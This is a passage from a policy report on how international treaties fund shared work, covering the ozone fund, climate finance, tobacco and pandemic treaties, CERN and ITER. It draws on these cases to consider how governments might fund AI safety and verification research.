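A government normally prepares a project with one of four agencies: the World Bank, the UN Development Programme, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) or the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). The fund's secretariat checks the costs, and an executive committee decides whether to pay.

The committee has 14 members, seven from donor countries and seven from recipients. It tries to reach consensus, but if it has to vote, a proposal needs two-thirds of all votes and a majority in each group. A proposal supported by all seven donors and three recipients would have ten of the 14 votes, more than two-thirds, but would fail because four of the seven recipients opposed it. Neither group can therefore impose conditions or spend the money without support from most of the other group.

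The committee meets twice a year. In July 2026 it approved $111.3 million for work in 93 countries (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026). Individual projects are often small. At one recent meeting, UNIDO obtained $14 million for 43 projects, an average of about $326,000 each (Zawya, *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*).

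Much of the money now goes to national plans instead of single factories. A government agrees to cut its use of a chemical on a fixed schedule, and the fund pays in instalments. In plans to end the use of HCFCs, the committee holds back 10 per cent of the money for refrigeration repair and maintenance until the last year. By the end of 2025, the committee had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and TEAP reports that 87 per cent were complete.

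### How the trade measures changed the choice

The Montreal Protocol also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. A year after it took effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could no longer export CFCs to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it kept to the same limits as members.

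The threat of losing trade grew as more countries joined. Suppose that complying costs a country 100, and that each member it can no longer trade with costs it 10. With five members, staying out costs only 50, so the country does better outside, but with more than ten members, staying out costs more than complying and the country does better to join.

The fund reduces the number of members needed to make joining worthwhile. If it pays 60 of the 100, the country pays only 40, and joining is worthwhile once there are more than four members. If it pays the whole incremental cost, even a country with no trade to lose has little reason to refuse. The money and the trade measures therefore reinforce each other, so it is hard to assign either a fixed share of the credit.

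The import ban also protected producers in member countries from outside competitors, so members had a reason to enforce it. Barrett argues that an agreement can be self-enforcing only if its members are willing to punish, and in this case punishing did them relatively little harm.

Members can also restrict a fellow member's trade. In 2025, they suspended a member's right to trade in a controlled chemical for the first time, ending all permitted trade in HCFCs with North Korea. Before that, a committee had usually dealt with violations through negotiation and plans for returning to compliance. The political scientist David Victor reviewed that procedure in 1996 and found that it had already contributed significantly to the protocol's effectiveness.

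### The assessment panels

Three panels of experts advise the members. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the state of the ozone layer, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies the consequences for health and nature. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examines which uses of a chemical could switch to an alternative, how soon and at what cost. Each produces a full assessment at least every four years.

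TEAP assesses whether industries can do without a chemical, a question on which governments would otherwise depend most heavily on companies. A manufacturer that says it cannot do without one may be right, or may want to avoid the expense. TEAP's members include engineers who know the equipment, and its five technical committees (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025) specialise in particular uses such as foams. The task force that prepared the 2026 funding estimate had 19 experts from 14 countries, including the United States, China and India. Some TEAP experts work for companies with a stake in the answer, which is a weakness, but drawing the panel from several countries and industries makes it harder for one company's view to prevail.

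The panels can also check governments' reports against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one CFC were rising even though production had officially ended. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again. Measurements now suggest that countries emit more HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing, than they report. No comparable check exists for AI, because a secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere. An AI treaty would therefore depend much more on verification research.

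### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it argued that the evidence was too weak to justify regulation, though it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were harmful. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont worked on substitutes for CFCs in other uses, but cut back this research around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely.

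In 1986, DuPont and the main American industry group came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. DuPont still resisted ending production completely, and in early March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month, a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out production.

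Judging by the timing, scientific evidence best explains the 1988 decision. It explains the 1986 change less well, because researchers still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists had reported in 1985.

Domestic regulation better explains the earlier change. A lawsuit was pushing American regulators towards new limits on CFCs. American producers had also already lost most of their spray-can market, while European producers had kept theirs. If limits were coming anyway, a treaty that also bound European competitors was better for DuPont than a law that applied only in the United States.

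When DuPont came to support limits on CFCs, it had promising chemicals but no substitute ready for large-scale use. It said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years, and expected them to cost more than CFCs. Customers had no reason to buy a more expensive refrigerant while CFCs remained legal. Limits would create a market for the new products, which could also be more profitable than CFCs. By then, CFCs were a commodity that brought in only a few per cent of DuPont's sales.

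The evidence made regulation more likely, and the prospect of regulation made research on substitutes a good investment. The substitutes were therefore partly a result of the limits. Once the protocol was in place, the main producers tested the toxicity of the new chemicals together so that each company did not have to repeat the same expensive studies.

### Separating the fund from the other causes

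Rich countries received nothing from the fund and had ended almost all CFC production by 1996, so the fund cannot explain their cuts. The limits and the substitutes mattered most for them. The United States would have gained even from acting alone. American regulators estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion up to 2075, and that the health benefits would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country followed. This corresponds to the case in the earlier example of five developers where one payer profits from its own project.

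China and India are the best evidence that the fund mattered. Both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and said they needed help with the costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after donors had agreed to pay. They had large home markets and made their own CFCs, so a trade ban threatened them less than it threatened small importers. Without the fund, they might have become the world's main CFC producers as rich countries stopped making them.

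Many smaller developing countries joined the protocol after 1990, and 110 developing countries had committed themselves to it by May 1997, according to *International Environment*. But the trade measures took effect over the same years, so the timing cannot show whether the fund led the smaller countries to join.

Taiwan shows more clearly how trade measures worked on their own. It could not join the protocol because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it received no money from the fund. It adopted the limits anyway, largely to protect its exports. Russia shows how a lack of money could delay compliance. It was a member but did not qualify for the fund, and it missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. It closed its remaining CFC plants in 2000, after other international donors had paid part of the cost. Russia's economy was also collapsing in the 1990s, so the delay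 had more than one cause.

Neither money nor trade measures worked quickly where no good substitute existed. In July 2026, members were still discussing the use of halon 1301 to put out fires on civil aircraft, more than three decades after rich countries had stopped producing it for most purposes. Aircraft need an extinguishing agent that is light, works quickly and does not poison passengers. Replacements have been hard to find, so users rely on recycled halon.

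The fund probably made the most difference in large developing countries with their own CFC industries. It also sped up conversions elsewhere, but it could do so only because substitutes for CFCs already existed.

### Known substitutes and unknown methods

The fund's spending rule depends on a known substitute. Its committee can find out what a refrigerator factory needs to buy, how much that costs and how many kilograms of CFCs the change will eliminate. A committee could not answer similar questions about a proposal to find a reliable way of detecting deception inside an AI model, because nobody knows which equipment or method will work, and a well-run project may find nothing. The incremental cost is also unclear, since it is hard to know how much a company would have spent on the same problem without the grant.

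The rule would work better for spreading safety methods that already exist. A fund could pay the extra cost for a developer in a poorer country to adopt an established test or protect its model weights, calculating that cost much as the Multilateral Fund does. But most frontier AI companies are in rich countries and can afford such measures, so the fund would reach few of the developers that matter most.

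The chemical companies' own search for substitutes, which they paid for because governments had limited the old products, is the closer parallel to safety research. A binding rule that kept unsafe AI systems off the market could likewise lead companies to invest in safety without a common fund. But DuPont already had promising chemicals to develop and expected to sell the result. AI developers have no method they know will control much more capable systems, and some of the most useful research, such as verification, may never become a product.

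An AI safety research fund could copy some parts of the Multilateral Fund almost unchanged, including its contribution formula, balanced committee and regular expert estimate of needs. Cost need not be an obstacle, since the Multilateral Fund will receive $120 million a year in new contributions, less than a third of the estimated $400 million that Coefficient Giving alone gave to AI safety in 2025. The research fund would mainly need a different rule for choosing projects, based on expert judgement of which questions are worth pursuing, and would have to accept that many grants would fail.

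## What do the climate and health treaties show about weak or voluntary funding?

A treaty can oblige governments to provide money without fixing how much, so the amount depends on what each government is willing to give. The climate convention works this way, and its largest fund has lost about $5 billion in promised contributions since 2025. The tobacco convention has a tiny compulsory budget, but this matters less because its main measures cost governments little. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but it does not yet bind any of them.

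### A duty with no amount

Under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), adopted in 1992, a listed group of developed countries "shall provide new and additional financial resources" to help developing countries carry out the treaty. The 2015 Paris Agreement, a treaty under the convention, repeats the duty to provide finance. Neither text sets a total or a formula for dividing it, so it is hard to show that any particular donor has given too little. The ozone treaty's fund, by contrast, assigns each donor a share of the contributions.

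Australia's pledges to the Green Climate Fund, the largest fund serving the convention, show how much freedom this leaves. Australia pledged A$200 million in the first round in 2014, nothing in the second in 2019 and A$50 million in the third in 2023, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions (Initial Resource Mobilization)* (2026). Throughout this period, Australia was on the list of countries that owe finance. South Korea, which is not on the list, pledged $300 million in the third round, nearly nine times as much as Australia.

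Governments still disagree about what the duty means. GCF Watch's *Daily Updates* (2026), a record by civil society observers, describes the dispute at the fund's June 2026 board meeting. The French member argued that developed countries must provide climate finance in general but do not have to give it to this fund. Members from developing countries replied that developed countries are legally obliged to be its main contributors. The French reading fits the wording better. Under that reading, no single fund is guaranteed money, even if every donor obeys the treaty.

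### From a pledge to a project

A government contributing to the Green Climate Fund first announces a pledge, usually at a conference held every four years or so, and then signs an agreement with the fund. It pays in instalments, either in cash or in promissory notes that the fund can cash later. The fund's board approves projects, and the fund pays for them as the work proceeds.

| Stage | Total by spring 2026 |
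|---|---|
| Governments have pledged | $30.0 billion |
| Governments have signed agreements for | $29.2 billion |
| The fund has received, in cash and notes | $23.1 billion |
| The board has approved for projects | $20.2 billion |
| The fund has paid out | $6.6 billion |

These totals come from the Green Climate Fund's *Status of the GCF resources, portfolio and pipeline* (2026). The fund would have received $24.5 billion at the exchange rates it used to count the pledges, so currency movements have cost it about $1.4 billion.

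The largest drop in the table is between approval and payment, and donors do not directly cause it. The fund has received more than three times what it has paid out, but it cannot approve a project unless it holds enough cash and notes to cover the whole cost. In March 2026 it held $17.3 billion but had only about $1.4 billion free for new projects, because it had promised nearly all the rest. A cancelled pledge can therefore stop new projects even when the fund holds billions. In July the board agreed to test a less cautious way to calculate what the fund can spend, which could free nearly $6 billion.

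Governments paid nearly all the money they had committed in signed agreements for the first two rounds. By July 2026, they had paid all of the $9.3 billion for the first round and all but $23 million of the $9.9 billion for the second, with a final €20 million from Italy outstanding. For the third round, which runs from 2024 to 2027, they had paid $5.5 billion of $10.0 billion, but many instalments were not yet due. The largest pledge still without a signed agreement was a French loan of €415 million.

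This record omits the largest broken pledge. The United States pledged $3 billion in 2014 and another $3 billion in 2023, but paid only $2 billion. The Trump administration cancelled the remaining $4 billion or so in February 2025, Argus Media reports. The fund's table now lists the American pledge for the first round as $2 billion, fully paid, and has no American entry for the third. Including the cancelled $4 billion would raise total pledges to about $34 billion.

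Britain's cut was smaller but is more worrying for anyone designing a fund, because Britain had signed an agreement. In May 2026 the British government told the fund it would cut its pledge for the third round from £1.62 billion to £815 million. By the end of July it had paid £655 million, so the cut removed about five-sixths of what it still owed under the original agreement. The third round shrank from $10.6 billion to $9.6 billion.

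An observer at the June board meeting called the British cut unprecedented and said that Britain legally owed the money. Ghana's member had asked the board to discuss a policy on arrears, but it postponed the discussion to its next meeting. Even if Britain was in breach, the fund had no agreed way to respond. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor* that the British government said it made the cut because it needed to spend more on security, and that aid experts feared other donors would follow.

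The American and British cuts together equal about 15 per cent of everything governments had ever pledged to the fund. Neither government could take back money it had already paid, but instalments due in later years depend on the next government's budget. The fund encourages early payment by giving donors credit for it, and Sweden had paid its entire third-round pledge of 8 billion kronor by July 2026.

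### The $100 billion goal

In 2009, developed countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They first reached the goal in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion. The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, so these figures come from the donors' own organisation.

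The collective goal probably had some influence even though no country was assigned a share. It gave campaigners a number to hold governments to, and finance did rise. But the total includes aid from individual governments, loans from development banks, and private investment that public money helped to attract. Eurodad, a network of European groups that campaign on debt, objects in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* that much of the growth came through development banks and private investors, and that loans still make up most of the public part.

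Loans count in full towards the goal and in the headline total of $136.7 billion, even though a government that is later repaid with interest gives up much less than it lent. The Green Climate Fund also calculates a loan's "grant equivalent", the size of a gift that would be worth as much to the recipient. It values France's first-round loan of $381 million at $105 million, and Canada's loan of $102 million at $20 million.

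Governments also never agreed what the convention's "new and additional" money should be additional to. A donor can therefore report an increase by moving money from health aid to climate projects or by changing what it counts. Britain plans to spend about £6 billion on climate aid over three years. Gabbatiss calculates that this would roughly halve its annual spending, after allowing for inflation and accounting changes.

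In 2024, governments agreed a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, within a wider target of $1.3 trillion from all public and private sources (IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*). Developed countries are to take the lead, but the goal again doesn't set each country's share. Climate finance grew by 3 per cent in 2024. At that rate it would reach about $190 billion in 2035. Reaching the goal would require growth of more than 7 per cent a year, though this comparison is rough because the two goals count slightly different things. Abnett (2026) notes in *Wealthy countries’ climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says* that the 2025 figures may show a fall because of American cuts.

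Companies and governments could meet a similar target for AI safety research by relabelling product testing, much as donors can relabel aid.

### What the United States has left

Official documents show four withdrawals since January 2025 that bear on these treaties and their budgets.

| Treaty or body | First formal step | Withdrawal takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) | 20 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
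| Paris Agreement | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Green Climate Fund | 8 January 2026 | 8 January 2026 |
| UNFCCC | 7 January 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

The White House memorandum *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the UNFCCC among 66 bodies to leave, along with the panel of scientists that assesses climate research. The United Nations (2026) received formal notice on 27 February 2026, which started the convention's one-year waiting period. The Paris Agreement has the same waiting period (United Nations, *Paris Agreement*, 2025). But the United States withdrew from the Green Climate Fund immediately and gave up its board seat the same day (US Treasury, *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund*, 2026).

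Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains that a country that leaves the UNFCCC also leaves its protocols. If a framework convention on AI had a similar rule, a government could end its duty to pay into a research fund by leaving the convention, even if the protocol that created the fund had no exit clause of its own.

Most of the funding that WHO lost when the United States withdrew was voluntary. According to the *Fact Sheet* from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), American assessed contributions, which members are required to pay, had averaged about $111 million a year, and voluntary ones about $570 million. The United States could therefore have stopped giving roughly 84 per cent of the money without leaving WHO.

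The United States did not pay all of its assessed contributions either. *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the country left with $278 million unpaid for 2024 and 2025. It adds that the State Department said the US would make no payment before withdrawing. The Associated Press's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026) puts the debt at more than $130 million, also citing WHO. The lower figure is close to one year's dues, which may explain the difference.

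WHO maintains that the withdrawal is incomplete until the United States pays what it owes. Its members moved to suspend American voting rights over the debt, along with those of nine developing countries (Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*). Losing a vote might worry a country that wants to stay, but it doesn't matter to the United States, which considers itself to have already left.

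As a result, WHO cut its planned spending on core work for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. By May 2026, its emergency operations were also $553 million short, according to Health Policy Watch's *Operational Risks Amidst WHO Cuts*.

Assessed contributions prevented a worse result. In May 2025 the remaining members voted to raise them by 20 per cent, the second such rise in two years (WHO, 2025). By February 2026 WHO had found about 85 per cent of its core budget. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told members that without the increase "we would have been in a far worse situation" (UN News, 2026). He had an interest in praising members who had just agreed to pay more, but his claim is credible because a vote to raise dues commits all members at once.

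The Green Climate Fund has no equivalent, so when Britain halved its pledge, the board could only ask other governments to give more, and most of them were cutting aid too. In April 2026 the Global Environment Facility, an older fund that serves several environmental treaties, raised $3.9 billion, its lowest total in 20 years, according to *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) by the American environmental group NRDC.

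The memorandum's list does not include the Montreal Protocol, and American delegates were still negotiating over the ozone fund in July 2026. A legal duty to pay assessed contributions therefore did not drive the United States out, even under an administration hostile to international bodies. The formula for those contributions is probably not why it stayed, though, because the sums are small and leaving could have exposed American chemical companies to the treaty's trade measures.

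### The tobacco convention

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control took effect in 2005 and has 183 parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Within three years of joining, a party must require health warnings on at least 30 per cent of the main faces of cigarette packets. Within five years, it must ban tobacco advertising as far as its constitution allows. The duties on taxes are less exact. Parties must also protect their health policies from the tobacco industry.

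The convention requires very little money from its parties. Assessed contributions for 2026 and 2027 total $8.8 million, an average of about $24,000 a year for each party. Governments pay for their own tobacco programmes, and any help they get through the treaty depends mostly on voluntary contributions.

A shortage of voluntary money matters less than it might for tobacco control, because the most effective measure, raising the cigarette tax, brings in more revenue, at least for a time. Advertising bans and printed warnings are cheap to introduce. A poor country may still need help to draft the laws, train inspectors or answer a lawsuit from a tobacco company, and a shortage would do the most damage there.

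The convention's only protocol is more expensive to carry out. To curb smuggling, it requires parties to license manufacturers and mark packets so that officials can trace them from factory to shop. Governments adopted it in November 2012, but it took almost six years to get the 40 ratifications needed to take effect. Fewer than half of the convention's parties have joined it. Cost is one likely reason, since a tracing system needs equipment and trained staff, although tobacco companies have also tried to influence how such systems work.

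Smoking has become less common since the convention took effect, but it was already declining in many countries. Researchers have tried to separate the treaty's effect from the existing trend, with mixed results.

*Implementation of Key Demand-Reduction Measures of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control and Change in Smoking Prevalence in 126 Countries* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) examined five kinds of policy that the treaty encourages, including high taxes, smoke-free places and advertising bans. Average smoking prevalence in the 126 countries fell from 24.7 per cent in 2005 to 22.2 per cent in 2015. Each additional policy that a country had adopted in its strictest form was associated with a further fall of about 1.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the policies work, but weaker evidence that the treaty does, because a government that was serious about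 smoking might have adopted them anyway.

Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) found a less favourable result in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on Global Cigarette Consumption*. They used consumption figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which account for more than 95 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption. They projected the trend from before 2003, when governments adopted the convention, and compared it with actual consumption afterwards. Global consumption did not fall any faster after 2003. In rich countries, annual consumption ended up more than 1,000 cigarettes per adult below the projection, while in poor and middle-income countries it was more than 500 above it.

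Using 2003 as the starting point for every country may hide an effect, since some ratified years later than others. In *Reductions in Smoking Due to Ratification of the Framework Convention for Tobacco Control in 171 Countries*, Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) instead compared smoking before and after ratification. They found that after a country ratified, fewer young people smoked and more middle-aged smokers quit. However, governments choose when to ratify, and may do so when they have already decided to act.

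The evidence suggests that the policies reduce smoking and that the treaty may have helped some governments adopt them, but any acceleration in the worldwide decline in smoking was too small or too late for Hoffman and colleagues to detect. Poor countries' lack of help in carrying out their duties could explain the split between rich and poor countries, but rising incomes or tobacco companies' search for new customers could explain it equally well. The split therefore does not prove that more money would have changed the result.

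### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

In May 2025, WHO's members adopted a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics, after more than three years of negotiation. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States was absent, having announced its withdrawal from WHO, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

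Members had agreed on much of the text by leaving the most difficult part to an annex, which is to set up a system in which countries share pathogens and receive benefits in return. When a country finds a dangerous new virus and quickly shares samples and genetic data, companies can use them to make vaccines and tests. But many poorer countries waited a long time for vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the main text, companies that take part would make 20 per cent of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

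The negotiators had a year to finish the annex and missed the deadline. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, extended the talks by up to a year. The negotiators are to present a result to the 2027 Assembly, or to a special session in 2026 if they finish early. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts when they gain access to a pathogen.

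The agreement cannot take effect without the annex, as The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) explains. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it. This protects poorer countries from having to share samples under a treaty that leaves them waiting indefinitely for vaccines. But it also means that one unresolved dispute holds up everything else in the agreement, including duties that nobody opposes.

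The finance provisions are much less ambitious. The agreement relies on a "coordinating financial mechanism" that identifies countries' needs, matches them with existing sources of money and encourages voluntary contributions. It sets no assessed contributions for pandemic preparedness. Parties promise to maintain or increase their own spending within their available means, so a government in financial trouble could spend less and still claim to comply. Even if negotiators complete the annex, the treaty will not guarantee any particular sum.

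### What discretionary money leaves open

| | Climate convention | Tobacco convention | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal duty** | Listed developed countries must provide finance, with no set amount | Parties must adopt control measures and fund their own programmes | None in force |
| **Source of money** | Pledges, loans, development banks and private investment | Small assessed contributions; voluntary money for most help to countries | Domestic budgets and voluntary contributions |
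| **Amount paid** | $23.1 billion received by the Green Climate Fund; $136.7 billion from all counted sources in 2024 | $4.4 million a year in assessed contributions due | Nothing under the agreement |
| **Measured effect** | $100 billion goal met two years late; the treaty's own contribution is unclear | Policies reduce smoking; no clear worldwide acceleration | None yet |

The climate row shows that discretionary funding can raise a lot of money. The Green Climate Fund has received more than four times the roughly $5 billion that governments agreed to give the ozone fund over 36 years. A research fund that depended on pledges might likewise start larger than one that waited for governments to agree on a formula. But discretionary funding is hard to sustain. Britain went from the climate fund's largest donor to its fourth largest with a single notice, and no rule required anyone to make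 up the loss.

AI safety research would suffer more from such a cut than tobacco control does. Governments can carry out much of the tobacco convention by passing laws, some of which raise revenue, but research has to be paid for. If a funder halves a team's budget in the third year of a four-year project to develop inspection methods, the team cannot simply deliver half the results, because staff leave and the unfinished tools may be useless. A treaty could require every government to "support" such research without guaranteeing that team any money.

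## How could a treaty pay for shared safety research?

A treaty could charge governments by formula, accept equipment or services instead of cash, or require governments to tax AI companies. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, charges its members by formula. ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, receives most of its contributions as finished parts. Governments could afford to provide $1 billion a year for AI safety research by any of these methods. It would be harder to keep the largest contributors from leaving and to get developers to use the results.

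### How CERN charges its members

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member pays in proportion to its national income, averaged over three years. A council of member states can cap the largest share and reduce a poorer country's bill. For 2026, the 25 members owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs, according to CERN.

| Member | Share of contributions | Payment in 2026 (million francs) |
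|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4% | 252 |
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 186 |
| France | 13.0% | 160 |
| Italy | 9.6% | 119 |
| Estonia | 0.2% | 2 |
| The other 20 members | 41.7% | 514 |

Each member has one vote, so Estonia has as much say as Germany, which pays 121 times as much. The council adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. Based on the 2026 shares, the 17 smallest payers could outvote the other eight, which provide 77 per cent of the money. Large payers have had some protection in the finance committee, which examines the figures before the council does. CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) shows that the committee needed the support of two-thirds of the members, including states that paid at least 51 per cent of the total, to recommend that year's scale of contributions. Under that rule, Germany, Britain, France and Italy could together block such a recommendation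 today.

A member loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined, and two-thirds of the members can expel a member that doesn't pay. Members can also take unresolved disputes to the International Court of Justice. The Green Climate Fund had no comparable way to respond when Britain halved its pledge.

CERN's convention also makes it harder to gain by leaving early or joining late. A departing member must pay until the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, so a state that gave notice in June 2027 would owe contributions until December 2028. A state that joins late must pay towards equipment the existing members have already bought, which reduces their bills.

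CERN must publish its results or make them generally available, and it may not do military work. It must also try to avoid repeating research under way in its members' institutes. An AI safety fund could copy the rule on duplication directly. Openness is easier in particle physics, where a new result rarely gives a company a product or helps anyone build a weapon.

Members pay only for the research programmes they join, but they must join at least one of the basic ones. An AI fund could make verification research its basic programme and leave tests of dangerous abilities optional. A government nervous about sharing such tests could still contribute to the rest.

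### How ITER takes payment in parts

ITER has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe is responsible for about 45.6 per cent of the construction costs and the others for 9.1 per cent each. Members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions as components, systems or buildings, and each member receives all the scientific results, according to ITER.

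ITER's *FAQs* explain how the project compares a magnet from one country with a building from another. The project divided the work into about 140 packages and gave each a value in a special unit, worth €2,132 in 2025. Members receive credit for each component when they complete it. A member would receive credit worth about €21.3 million for a magnet valued at 10,000 units. If the magnet cost €30 million to make, the member would bear the extra €8.7 million.

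Governments like this system because they spend most of the money at home, where their own companies learn to build fusion equipment. The drawback is that parts made by seven members must fit together. ITER lists the growth from four members to seven among the causes of its rising costs, because it created more points where one member's work had to match another's.

The original estimate for building ITER, based on a 2001 design, was €5 billion, which left out some labour costs, price rises and a reserve for unexpected costs. Later estimates put construction at about €13 billion if all manufacturing took place in Europe, and a 2016 revision added €4 billion. In 2024 the project's managers proposed a further €5 billion, according to ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*. These figures cover different costs, so they cannot simply be added together. Nobody can give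 a precise total, because most member governments do not have to publish what their components cost.

The 2024 plan also moved the start of experiments with ITER's intended fuel from 2035 to 2039. The nine-year delay mentioned earlier is in the reactor's first operation, now due in 2034 instead of 2025, though with a more complete machine. The pandemic slowed factories, and some major components needed repair.

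ITER's recent record is better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that in July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of the reactor chamber's nine sections almost six months ahead of schedule. ITER's director-general wrote that its council had approved the expected costs to the end of 2028, but that governments still had to agree (Barabaschi, 2025).

The project has also kept political rivals together. Russia still takes part despite European sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026). Payment in kind may help, since expelling a member could mean losing a part that nobody else makes. But it does not stop members from leaving. The United States left in the late 1990s and later rejoined, and Britain dropped out after leaving the European Union.

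For AI safety research, contributions in kind could include computing time, access to models or the work of government scientists. The fund would need to fix the value of these contributions in advance, or a contributor might claim credit for outdated chips at their original price. It would also help if the fund gave credit only after delivery. A public record of the computing power delivered, measured in fixed units, would have shown within months whether OpenAI's superalignment team was getting what the company had promised.

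Payment in kind would not work for the research findings themselves, because no government can promise to deliver a discovery.

### A discovery still needs users

Economists who study climate treaties have asked whether countries would cooperate more easily on research than on cutting emissions. In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Barrett considered two agreements, one to fund research into a new technology and one to adopt it. He was mostly pessimistic, because countries can free-ride on the research, and even a successful discovery achieves little if they then free-ride on its adoption.

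In the earlier example of five AI developers, suppose that research costing 100 produces a new safety method. Using the method costs a developer 60 in delays and lost sales, and each developer that uses it gives all five a benefit of 40. If everyone uses it, each gains 5 × 40 − 60 = 140 before paying for the research. But a developer's own use costs it 60 and brings it only 40, so developers that consider only their own gain won't use the method. The research then benefits no one, and developers that foresee this won't fund it.

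If another 100 of research reduces the cost of using the method from 60 to 30, each developer gains 10 by using it whatever the others do, so all five adopt it without an agreement. Each gains 5 × 40 − 30 = 170 before research costs. Two developers could split the whole research bill of 200 and still gain 70 each. The other three would gain 170 each without paying, but their free-riding would no longer stop the work.

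In *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, Hoel and de Zeeuw (2010) reached a more hopeful conclusion than Barrett by paying more attention to the research stage. They found that focusing on research can make cooperation more likely, and in the 2009 version they argued that it makes treaties more stable. For AI, this suggests spending money on making safety methods quick and cheap to use, as well as on discovering them, because a test that takes an hour will spread more easily than one that delays a release by three months.

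Barrett allowed an exception for technologies that become more useful as more countries adopt them. Some verification tools may be like this. An inspection method that only one government trusts is of little use in an agreement between rivals, and it becomes more useful to each government as others accept it.

The hope of a breakthrough can also make governments less careful. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg's *Non-cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology* describes "double free-riding", in which countries invest too little in clean technology and pollute too much. An AI developer might similarly spend little on safety research and skip costly precautions, expecting someone else to find an easier solution.

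Sharing results with everyone could also give countries less reason to join. A summary of climate research from the London School of Economics reports that 40 per cent fewer countries would be expected to join an agreement that shared its clean energy innovations with outsiders. According to the same research, sharing is still better where the returns are modest, because outsiders then adopt the technology too. The case for sharing AI safety research is strong, because a careless developer outside the treaty could harm its members. The treaty would therefore need to reward membership in other ways, such as a vote on research priorities or time on a shared computing cluster.

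### What the AI proposals would fund

The most direct proposal for common funding came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and Western countries. Participants at the September 2024 meeting in Venice included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

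IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would pay for basic safety research and for ways to check developers' claims without revealing their secrets. For example, a government might use these methods to confirm a company's test results or to check whether the company uses the safeguards it describes. Later, governments could use similar methods to check each other's declarations of large training runs. The research might cover special features on AI chips, software that records what a developer has done, and procedures for independent audits.

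The statement calls for many governments and philanthropists to pay, so that no single funder controls the research. It says the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development, but gives no percentage or formula. Readers would disagree about whether 1 per cent, or $1 billion out of $100 billion, is significant.

The Venice proposal addresses the adoption problem Barrett identified. Besides the funds, IDAIS wants governments to require developers to show that advanced systems are safe before release, and it suggests making market access depend on meeting common standards. Developers that had to prove their systems safe would have a reason to use the methods the funds had paid for. The funds would be much less effective if governments accepted them without the requirement.

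Others have proposed a "CERN for AI". Some mean a joint laboratory for safety research, while others mean a computing cluster where European scientists and companies can train models. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared a €20 billion plan for large AI computing centres to CERN. The plan's main purpose was to help Europe compete, so even a successful centre of that kind might produce little safety research.

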